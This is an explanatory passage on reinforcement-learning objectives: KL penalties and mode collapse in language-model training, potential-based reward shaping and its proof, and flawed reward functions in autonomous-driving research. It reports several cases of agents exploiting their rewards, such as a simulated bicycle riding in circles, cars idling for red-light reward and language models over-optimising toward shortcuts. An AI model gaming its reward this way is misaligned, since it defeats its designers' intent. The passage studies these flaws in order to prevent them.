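An entropy bonus handles the cliff better than ε-greedy exploration. With the bonus, the probability of a move falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the alternatives, so the agent very rarely steps off the cliff. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, an agent beside the cliff steps off 2.5% of the time, however large the penalty.

### The KL penalty in language models

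When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, π₀ is usually the model before this training. The penalty keeps the new model close to π₀, which helps preserve fluency and earlier abilities.

With a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β also acts as a tie-breaker. At β = 0, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. With a small positive β, the best policy is close to the old model with its wrong answers removed. In Dymetman's example, the old model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones with probabilities of 25% each. As β approaches zero, the correct answers' probabilities under the best policy approach 20%, 44% and 36%.

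The apparent case for a very small β may not hold in practice, because a real network may be unable to represent that policy. Dymetman compares two imperfect alternatives. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, while the other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The varied policy scores higher on the objective when β is above about 0.064, and the concentrated one scores higher when β is below that, so lowering β can push a limited model towards a few safe answers. Dymetman offers this as an explanation for why several studies found that training improves the accuracy of single answers but reduces the chance that at least one of many attempts is right, sometimes to below that of the original model.

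*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the objective itself causes the loss of variety. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, an answer with a reward of 1.00 ends up about 22,000 times as likely as an equally fluent one with a reward of 0.99. If two correct answers have the same reward, their relative probabilities never change, so one that started out 100 times rarer than the other stays 100 times rarer at every β.

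The point about small differences is convincing for graded rewards. But with rewards of only 0 and 1, the best policy keeps the old model's proportions among correct answers. The objective therefore explains why rare correct answers stay rare, but not why they become rarer. Dymetman's explanation, the limits of the network, fits that case better. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good answers that the old model rarely gave, and report more variety with no loss of quality.

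### Choosing β in practice

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. Dymetman cites the work behind Dr. GRPO and DAPO for the view that the penalty is too conservative for long reasoning. Experiments with larger penalties give this view some support. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising the penalty's coefficient β to 0.04 in GRPO delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. The paper was promoting another method, so its comparison may not show the penalty at its best.

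*ARMOR* (2026) examined models that were already starting to over-optimise their reward. At the usual strength, the penalty didn't stop them from concentrating on a few shortcuts, because it discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model but barely discourages dropping likely ones. At β = 1, the penalty held back every change, including useful ones.

The choice of reference policy can matter as much as β. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia language models of three sizes on rewards learned from human preferences. With an entropy bonus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three quickly became over-optimised, whatever the weight of the bonus. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. With a KL penalty instead, training was stable and effective even at 10⁻⁶, probably because the original model, used as the reference, gives nonsense a very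 low probability. The entropy bonus is equivalent to using a uniform reference, which treats nonsense and fluent text alike. The learning rate did not change either objective, but with the entropy bonus it affected whether training produced a usable model.

One way to make β easier to choose is to start from the share of correct answers the designer wants. For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman shows how to convert between the two, and the formula above gives

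1/β = log-odds of the target share − log-odds of the old model's share.

If the old model is right 20% of the time and the target accuracy is 95%, β should be about 0.23. But the old model's accuracy varies between questions. On a question it gets right only 1% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.23 is right 43% of the time, so a single β sets a much lower target for hard questions than for easy ones.

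## The bicycle that rode in circles: when added rewards change the best behaviour

Reward shaping, like a temperature, adds a term to the specified objective. The added term rewards the agent for intermediate behaviour. In 1998, such a reward led an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in circles instead of to its destination.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. They used Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that also updates the estimates for earlier steps. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing task in detail. At each step the agent observes the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, velocity and acceleration of the bicycle's tilt. It then chooses one of nine combinations of how hard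 to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. A fall gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has to stay upright for 1,000 seconds, or about 2.8 km.

These rewards alone don't encourage the agent to ride in any particular direction, and it would rarely reach a point a kilometre away by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but at first they didn't penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward during the half of each lap when it headed towards the goal and lost nothing during the other half. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function favoured this behaviour.

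(Some later accounts move the circles. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which uses the bicycle as an example of rewarding a means as if it were the end, has it circling the goal.)

Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined task with one network for balance and another for steering. Newer algorithms have learned to do both with a single agent and no shaping.

### A track with four positions

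Klassen's slides contain a small version of the problem. A track has four positions in a row, followed by the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. Assume the agent starts at the first position and can move forward or back, but not back from the first position.

Without discounting, going straight to the goal earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97, the best possible return. An agent that moves at random needs 16 steps on average to find the goal. If the goal were 100 steps away, the agent would need 10,000, so a designer might well want to help it.

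Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the three forward steps before the last one. Those steps now give +2, while a step back still gives −1. Going to the goal has a return of

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³,

and stepping forward and back forever has a return of

2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²).

| γ | Going to the goal | Forward and back forever | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
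| 0.9 | 78 | 6 | goal |
| 0.99 | 103 | 51 | goal |
| 0.999 | 106 | 501 | forward and back |
| 0.9999 | 106 | 5,001 | forward and back |

The change comes at γ ≈ 0.995, an effective horizon of about 200 steps. At γ = 0.999 the agent can get a slightly higher return, 504, by taking all three forward steps and then going back and forth next to the goal.

**Discounting can therefore hide a flaw in the shaping rewards.** An engineer who tests this reward function at γ = 0.99 sees an agent that learns quickly and always finishes. If the engineer later raises γ to 0.999, perhaps because the track is now longer, the agent may stop finishing. Raising γ corrected the behaviour in the two-loop problem, where the low γ was the cause. Here it makes the behaviour worse because the rewards themselves are wrong, even though the higher γ is closer to the designer's intention of counting all rewards equally.

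A larger reward at the goal only raises the threshold. If reaching the goal gives 1,000 instead of 100, going back and forth becomes optimal at γ ≈ 0.9995.

A time limit doesn't remove the flaw either. With no discounting and a limit of 200 steps, an agent that knows how many steps remain does best by going back and forth for 196 steps and then riding to the goal. It earns 98 + 106 = 204, compared with 106 for going there directly. A designer who records only whether the agent reached the goal would miss the flaw.

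### Making the bonuses cancel

The agent profits from going back and forth because it keeps the bonus when it undoes the progress. The remedy is to take the bonus away again on the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a general way to do this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

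to the reward for every step from s to s′. Here γ is the agent's own discount factor. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa.

Klassen repairs the example with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, with no discounting. The first three forward steps still give −1 + 3 = +2 each, as before, but a step back now gives −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back therefore totals −2, the same as without shaping. Going straight to the goal earns 106, which is 9 more than the original 97, and any detour reduces the shaped and original totals by the same amount.

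Potential works like height in the mountains. A hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they descended, whichever path they took. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the connection between potential shaping and conservative fields in physics.

With discounting, the cancellation works over time. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the shaping rewards add up to

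(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term. If the path never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence this amount, because it depends only on where the agent starts.

### The proof

The proof in Klassen's slides uses the Bellman equation, which the optimal values of any Markov decision process satisfy. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

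Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where R is the original reward for the step, E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′.

1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. The left side becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and the right side becomes E[R − Φ(s) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].
2. On the right, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. It doesn't depend on a′, so the subtraction can go inside the maximum: E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].
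3. Write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and F for γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The equation is now Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)].
4. This is the Bellman equation for the problem with shaped rewards R + F. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values of the shaped problem.
5. In each state, Q̂ differs from Q* by Φ(s), which is the same for every action. The action with the highest value is therefore the same in both problems.

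The proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer can use potential-based shaping without a model of the environment. The potential doesn't have to be accurate either.

Klassen also points out that shaping lowers the value of every policy in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). A policy whose return is 5 below the best without shaping is therefore still 5 below the best with it. So a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped rewards is also nearly optimal for the original ones, which matters because training rarely finds an exact optimum.

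The sufficiency result predates its best-known source. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had by 1975 already described transformations that leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### What the necessity result claims

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse result. If F doesn't have the potential form, there is some environment and some original reward function for which adding F changes the best behaviour. Without further assumptions about the environment, a designer therefore can't rule out that such a reward will lead to suboptimal policies, though it may be harmless in the designer's own environment.

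For example, a bonus of 1.5 for each forward step, with nothing taken away for a step back, does not have the potential form. It is harmless on the four-position track, where the step penalty of 1 makes a forward step worth +0.5 and a step back −1. Every round trip loses 0.5, so going to the goal remains optimal. But if the step penalty were only 0.5, a round trip would earn +1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and an undiscounted agent would again never finish. A designer who later reduced the penalty could therefore bring back the bicycle's problem without changing the bonus.

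*Reward Shaping* calls the result a partial converse because it assumes complete transition dynamics, a condition about which moves between states are possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead characterises all the changes to the reward function that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Potential shaping is the form to use when the designer doesn't know the environment well enough to check whether a bonus would change the optimal policies.

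### Matching the discount factors

The γ in the shaping term has to be the agent's own. Suppose a designer pays the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to an agent that discounts. This can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is proper potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The remainder is an extra reward on every step for being in a high-potential state.

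On the track, with γ = 0.99 and potentials of at most 9, the extra reward is at most 0.09 per step. It never outweighs the 100 for finishing. But suppose the designer multiplies the potentials by 30, to 0, 90, 180 and 270, and gives the goal a potential of 0. The returns from the last position before the goal are then:

| Shaping term | Stepping into the goal | Going back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
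| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with γ = 0.99 | −170 | −370 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −170 | −145 |

In the second row the agent does best by staying near the goal without ever reaching it.

Changing γ in only one place is an easy mistake. For example, an engineer may set γ to 0.99 for both the agent and the shaping term, and later raise only the agent's. A schedule that raises γ during training, as OpenAI Five's did, would also need to update γ in the shaping term.

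However, the correct form can penalise an agent for making progress. If the potential rises from 100 to 100.5 and γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 99.495 − 100 = −0.505. This penalty doesn't affect the optimal policy, because standing still brings a larger one, but it may mislead an agent that has only just started to learn.

### Where an attempt ends

Shaping can change the best behaviour when final states have different potentials. Suppose a delivery robot can finish at loading bay A, for a reward of 10, or at bay B, for a reward of 8. There is no discounting, and the potential is 0 at the start, 0 at A and 5 at B. Shaping adds 0 to the return for A and 5 to the return for B, which makes B the better choice, with a return of 13 compared with 10 for A.

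The theorem still holds here, but the simulator omits part of the process it describes. In theory, the agent stays in the final state forever. With γ below 1, it then receives γΦ − Φ on every further step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ, which cancels the potential it arrived with. A program that stops when the robot reaches the bay never subtracts this amount. Giving every final state a potential of 0 has the same effect as the missing steps, because the last step then removes the accumulated potential. Without discounting, the further steps cancel nothing, and the version of the theorem in Klassen's slides requires a potential of 0 in the final state.

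Klassen's goal has a potential of 9 instead of 0, which is harmless because the goal is the only possible ending and, without discounting, subtracting 9 from every potential leaves the shaping rewards unchanged. The bicycle task can end in at least two ways, by reaching the goal or by falling over. If the designer makes the potential rise near the goal and doesn't set it to 0 after a fall, the agent can keep the reward for getting close and then fall. Whether this makes falling worthwhile depends on the size of the penalty for falling. Time limits raise the same issue, since the agent may be in any state when time runs out.

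### Shaping as a head start

A potential can make a large difference to what an agent learns even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) identifies this difference exactly for agents that keep a table of values. He compares two Q-learning agents with the same learning rate. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives only the original rewards, but its initial estimates Q(s, a) are each higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that if both agents have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts throughout training.

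For example, with no discounting, the agent might move from the second position on the track, which has potential 3, to the third, which has potential 6.

- The agent with shaping starts with estimates of 0. Its reward is −1 + 3 = 2, so its target is 2 + 0 = 2, which is 2 above its estimate.
- The agent without shaping starts with estimates equal to the potentials. Its target is −1 + 6 = 5, which is also 2 above its estimate of 3.

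The two tables always differ by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values, such as ε-greedy, behaves identically for both agents. Wiewiora concludes that with a table it is simpler to set the initial values than to change the rewards. The result also holds for Sarsa. Large neural networks have no table entries to set, so shaping may still be useful for them.

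*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* quotes a textbook warning against using the reward signal to convey prior knowledge about how to achieve a goal. When values are stored in a table, designers can put this knowledge in the initial values instead, and learning gradually corrects any that are wrong.

A bad potential can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites results for tasks in which an agent has to find a goal as quickly as possible. The time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic.

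The reason is easiest to see when all initial values are equal. At γ = 0.99, with a step cost of 1 and initial values of 0, an action that doesn't reach the goal has a target of −1. The update lowers the action's value below those of untried actions, so the agent tries those next. With initial values of −1,000, the target is −1 − 990 = −991. The update then raises the action's value above those of untried actions, and an agent that explores little may repeat it for a long time. In shaping terms, a potential of −1,000 everywhere except at the goal adds a reward of +10 to each step that doesn't reach the goal, whichever action the agent takes.

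The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which the designer usually doesn't know. Klassen describes experiments by Ng and colleagues that used rough estimates instead. In one grid, moves succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell ten steps away had a potential of −12.5. In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole trip. This rewards the agent for reaching subgoals without giving it a reason to repeat them.

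### A good potential can replace a long horizon

If the potential equals the optimal value, the agent no longer needs to look ahead. On the unshaped track without discounting, the optimal values of the four positions are 97, 98, 99 and 100. With these as potentials, a forward step from the second position gives a reward of −1 + 99 − 98 = 0, and a step back gives −1 + 97 − 98 = −2, so an agent that considers only its next reward (γ = 0) chooses correctly.

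Westenbroek and colleagues (2022) used this idea to train robots directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023). The discount factor had to be higher when the estimated values were too inaccurate.

The theorem doesn't cover this use of shaping, because the shaping term and the agent have different discount factors. At γ = 0, the agent follows the potential even where it is wrong. If someone had estimated the third position at 90 instead of 99, a forward step from the second would give −9 and a step back −2, so the agent would turn around. A more far-sighted agent whose discount factor matched the shaping term's could learn that the estimate was wrong.

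### Shaping a running robot

Plain bonuses are still common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found shaping in at least 13 of 19 papers on self-driving, and OpenAI Five's rewards followed the potential form only loosely. Jeon and colleagues observe that most successful robotics applications use direct shaping, which rewards the agent for its current state. They tested whether the potential form does better on a realistic task.

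Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds and turning rates by controlling the ten joints in its legs. The agents learned with PPO at γ = 0.99. The baseline rewards covered following the commands, moving smoothly and efficiently, and staying upright. The shaping rewards encouraged an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. They ran each version ten times and compared them on the baseline rewards alone, so that the shaping rewards couldn't inflate the scores.

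All three versions ended up performing similarly. The potential form learned slightly faster and reached a slightly higher return than the others, but the advantage was marginal, unlike in earlier studies on simpler tasks. Its results were more consistent:

| Version | Variance across ten runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline rewards only | 2.025 |
| With direct shaping | 1.905 |
| With potential-based shaping | 0.946 |

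Potential-based and direct shaping differed more when the weights of the shaping rewards ranged from a tenth to ten times the tuned values. Potential-based shaping worked about equally well over most of this range. With direct shaping, higher weights led the robot to pursue the shaping rewards even when this made it run worse. The reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

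Even at the tuned weights, direct shaping influenced the final behaviour more. The robot's average height was 0.596 metres with direct shaping and 0.639 metres with the potential form. Which is better depends on why the designer chose 0.60 metres. If it was a hint to help the robot learn to stand, the potential form correctly lets the robot depart from it. If the robot has to stay at that height, perhaps to fit under something, the height belongs in the objective and the potential form is the wrong choice.

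Without shaping, the robots ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Jeon and colleagues think the inward stance helped the robots stay upright early in training and then persisted. If so, a better gait already earned more reward under the baseline, and shaping helped the agents find it.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem exactly, because Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term while the agent used 0.99. They found that using 0.99 in both could make learning unstable, and they acknowledge that their choice gives up the theorem's guarantee. The departure is small, though, because by the formula above their shaping equals the correct form plus 1% of a direct reward for the same quantity. The comparison is still informative, although it covers only one robot and one task.

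### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns more about the task. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but *Reward Shaping* notes that Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that vary with time. The shaping term becomes

γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time step. The sum still cancels, because each step subtracts exactly the potential that the previous step added.

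Many current training systems store past experiences and reuse them later, which can break this cancellation. Suppose the program stores a forward step with a shaping reward of +3, and the potential then changes so that a step back earns −1. An agent that learns from both records gets a net bonus of 2 for a round trip, which recreates the bicycle's problem. The program can avoid this mismatch by storing only the original reward and recalculating the shaping term each time it reuses an experience. Reward normalisation, which divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, can also break the cancellation. If the program divides the +3 for a forward step by 1 and the −3 for a later step back by 2, the agent gains 1.5 per round trip.

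*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that change the reward during training, including rewards from human feedback and from large pretrained models. The review examines when the guarantees still hold with stored experience, learned value estimates and normalisation. It leaves open how quickly a shaping reward can change before it makes learning unstable.

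## Autonomous driving: checking published reward functions for flaws

A simulated car may crash because it learned poorly or because its objective penalizes crashes only lightly, and watching the car doesn't show which. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Bradley Knox and four colleagues, therefore examines the reward functions directly, without training any agents. It appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023.

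Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they had found in leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten of these closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors, and developed eight checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
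| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
| Does it allow too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Can the agent learn to exploit a loophole? | One mild case, no catastrophic ones |
| Are any desired outcomes missing? | Yes, in all 10 |
| Does it count any outcome twice? | No figure given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
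| Is the description incomplete? | Yes, in 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first five checks means that the reward function has a flaw. The last three are warnings.

### Rewards for a style of driving

Knox and colleagues' rule is that a reward function should measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. Many of the papers instead rewarded habits that usually go with good driving. It is easy to think of situations in which these rewards discourage it:

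- A penalty for distance from the lane centre discourages moving over to give a cyclist more room.
- A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver.
- A penalty for entering the opposite lane discourages steering around a child who runs into the road.
- A penalty for turning the wheel discourages swerving.
- A reward for overtaking encourages it even where it saves no time.

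The harm such a term does depends on its size. In one paper, the penalty for a lane change was 0.01, the same as for driving 1% below the desired speed for a single two-second step. A penalty that small could change the choice only between nearly equal options.

A penalty for something people care about, such as fuel use, can also discourage a safe manoeuvre, because it slightly reduces the reward for accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues reply that saving fuel is a real benefit, so if the penalty is weighted correctly, any trade-off between fuel and safety increases the overall value of the drive. By contrast, nobody wants a car to be in the middle of its lane for its own sake, so an agent rewarded for staying there can collect more of that reward while the drive as a whole gets worse.

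Eight of the ten closely examined papers used reward shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the true ones or gave a guarantee like the one potential-based shaping provides. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those discussed the harm. In that paper, the reward kept the racing cars near the centre of the track, so they missed the best line.

### A crash compared with a parked car

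The preference test compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone would prefer the parked car, and they calculate the undiscounted return of each drive. They could do this for nine of the ten papers, and in seven the crash had the higher return. (One of the seven was about a racing video game, where this ranking may be acceptable.)

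The table shows four of the nine. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator, and its developers published a reward function with it in 2017. CIRL is a system that learned to drive in CARLA, LeTS-Drive drives through crowds, and Isele and colleagues' agent crosses intersections.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
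| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(The paper prints −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash, but its formula and its later results require about −2,342.)

CARLA's reward function adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a crash that destroys the car, so 0.02 millimetres of progress offsets the crash. CIRL's reward function adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second, so a car at 60 km/h receives 60 per step. It subtracts 100 for hitting a pedestrian, which is less than the car receives for 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed.

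The successful drive still has the highest return in all nine cases, so an agent that can easily avoid a crash has a reason to do so. The flaw matters when the car can't drive safely, for instance on an icy road, and should stay where it is. It also matters when the agent can gain speed by accepting a little more risk.

### How much risk the reward allows

Two papers passed the preference test, those on LeTS-Drive and on Isele and colleagues' agent. A further test measures how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. If p is the probability of a successful drive and every other drive ends in a crash, the two options are equally good when

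p × (return of success) + (1 − p) × (return of crash) = return of staying parked.

Isele and colleagues' reward function subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for a successful crossing. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers 20 metres, and that a car that never moves waits until the 20-second time limit.

- Success takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
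- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Waiting takes 100 steps and returns −1.

Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

Driving therefore has a higher return than waiting if fewer than 16.5% of crossings end in a crash. At 16.5%, there are about 5.06 successful crossings per crash. Including the half-crossing before the crash, that is 5.56 crossings of 20 metres each, or 0.11 km per collision.

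LeTS-Drive's reward function, the strictest of the nine, comes out at 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues calculate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, who would therefore drive about 2,000 km per collision. They multiplied the teenage crash rate by 37 to allow for alcohol, so a sober driver of that age would drive about 75,000 km per collision. These figures are rough, and the 2021 preprint of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* gave a factor of 4,666 instead of 2,000.

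The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Isele and colleagues, because the human figures cover all kinds of road and count only police-recorded collisions, while their agent only crosses intersections. But one crash in six crossings is still far too many. Matching even the drunk teenager's distance per collision would require a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

A penalty that large may prevent learning. Early in training the agent drives badly, so it may correctly learn that driving is not worth the risk, stop moving and never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The small penalty is then temporary shaping, and the final objective is the intended one.

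The concern is reasonable, since *DriveMind* (2025) describes agents whose large safety penalties made them drive comfortably but often too cautiously. It also describes agents that were penalized only for collisions and ended up hardly moving. That result is weaker evidence, because an agent with no reward for progress has nothing to gain by driving.

### Time limits, steps and discounting

The return from waiting at the intersection also depends on settings outside the reward function. The next table recalculates the highest crash rate at which driving still has a higher return than waiting. Each row after the first changes one setting and keeps the rewards the same.

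| Setting | Return from waiting | Highest crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2-second steps, 20-second limit, no discounting | −1.00 | 17% |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.63 | 13% |
| 0.1-second steps | −2.00 | 24% |
| 60-second limit | −3.00 | 35% |

Isele and colleagues used the 60-second limit for intersections where the agent's view was blocked, presumably to give the agent time to look. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, the longer limit doubles the acceptable crash rate in the situation that calls for more caution.

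Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their tests because, for tasks that end, they regard it as part of the learning method. Nearly all the papers discounted in training, though. Eight of the ten used γ = 0.99, as far as their authors could tell, but their time steps ranged from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds, so their effective horizons ranged from 3.3 to 200 seconds. CIRL used γ = 0.9 with steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives an effective horizon of one second. At 60 km/h, a collision 50 metres ahead is three seconds away, so CIRL's discounting reduces its penalty to 4% of the full value.

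The termination rule can also matter more than the penalty. A CIRL car at 60 km/h has an expected discounted return of about 600 from continuing to drive. A crash ends the attempt, so the car loses that 600 in addition to the penalty of 100.

Designers still differ on whether a collision should end the drive. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, but can keep driving afterwards. A car that crashes once and then arrives therefore gets 0.25, which is better than staying parked. If the collision ended the drive, the car would get −0.75, and staying parked would be better. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw each car's collision weight at random between 0 and 1, and a collision ends the drive only if the weight is at least 0.5. They do this to fill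 the simulator with different kinds of driver, so a reckless car there isn't a design error.

Readers could seldom have done these calculations from the original papers alone. Only the CIRL paper fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination rules and step length. Knox and colleagues asked the other nine papers' authors for the missing details, but the authors didn't always know them. The CARLA paper's first author only suspected that γ had been 0.99, and another paper's first author didn't know how long a simulator step lasted in seconds.

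### Putting a price on outcomes

Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that a driving objective should probably cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. These are measured in different units, which may be one reason designers set the weights by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money. The return of a drive would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects.

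Some prices already exist, such as the "value of statistical life" that government agencies use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. Suppose a faster route saves a passenger five minutes but adds a 1 in 10 million risk of a death, which costs $1.16 at that figure. The faster route is better if the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, because five minutes are then worth $1.67, but the slower route is better at $10 an hour, when they are worth 83 cents. This method doesn't require anyone to tune a weight on safety, and people can argue about the prices without understanding the learning algorithm.

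Other outcomes are harder to value. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, but these penalties leave out the harm to other people. Passenger surveys are biased, and late braking may frighten a passenger even when it is safe. Progress towards the destination is also hard to reward correctly. If each kilometre earns the same amount, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second.

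Adding up money across people also hides who gains and who loses. In the example above, the passenger saves time, but a pedestrian may bear the added risk. Knox and colleagues offered the idea as a starting point and did not build a complete reward function from it. They knew of no driving system that used money as its objective.

### Driving rewards since the survey

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier reward function, Roach, that gives a car points for matching the speed, position and direction chosen by a set of hand-written rules. A car standing at a red light gets the full reward for correct speed at every step. Since traffic lights in the CARLA simulator are red most of the time, some cars learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but at the end of training, the cars still slowed down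 as they approached green lights.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced these terms with the percentage of the route completed, so a car can collect at most 100 points. Speeding and other minor violations reduce the points it earns while they occur, and a collision ends the drive. They evaluated the results with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the completed share of the route by a factor that falls with each violation.

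| Reward function | Score, 256 samples per update | Score, 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The shaped reward worked better at the usual setting. With larger updates, the Roach agent got stuck in a policy of not driving on many routes, while the simpler reward gave the best result of the four. A later CaRL agent trained on 300 million samples scored 64. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it had information about the coming traffic scenarios that the learning agents lacked. This is a good example of the evidence Knox and colleagues had called for that agents can learn to drive without shaping.

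CaRL still fails the preference test. It deducts 1 point for a collision, so a car that crashes halfway gets 49 points and a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that, early in training, it wouldn't discourage cars from starting to drive. The driving score also ranks the crashed car above the parked one, since a parked car completes none of its route. As in the taxi example, CaRL gives half the points to a car that always stops halfway.

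Other recent reward functions have similar problems. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If these were the only rewards, a car that hit someone on 60% of its trips and arrived on the rest would average +1 per trip, compared with 0 for staying parked. The full objective may also include a separate constraint on risk, as is usual in safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would receive indefinitely.

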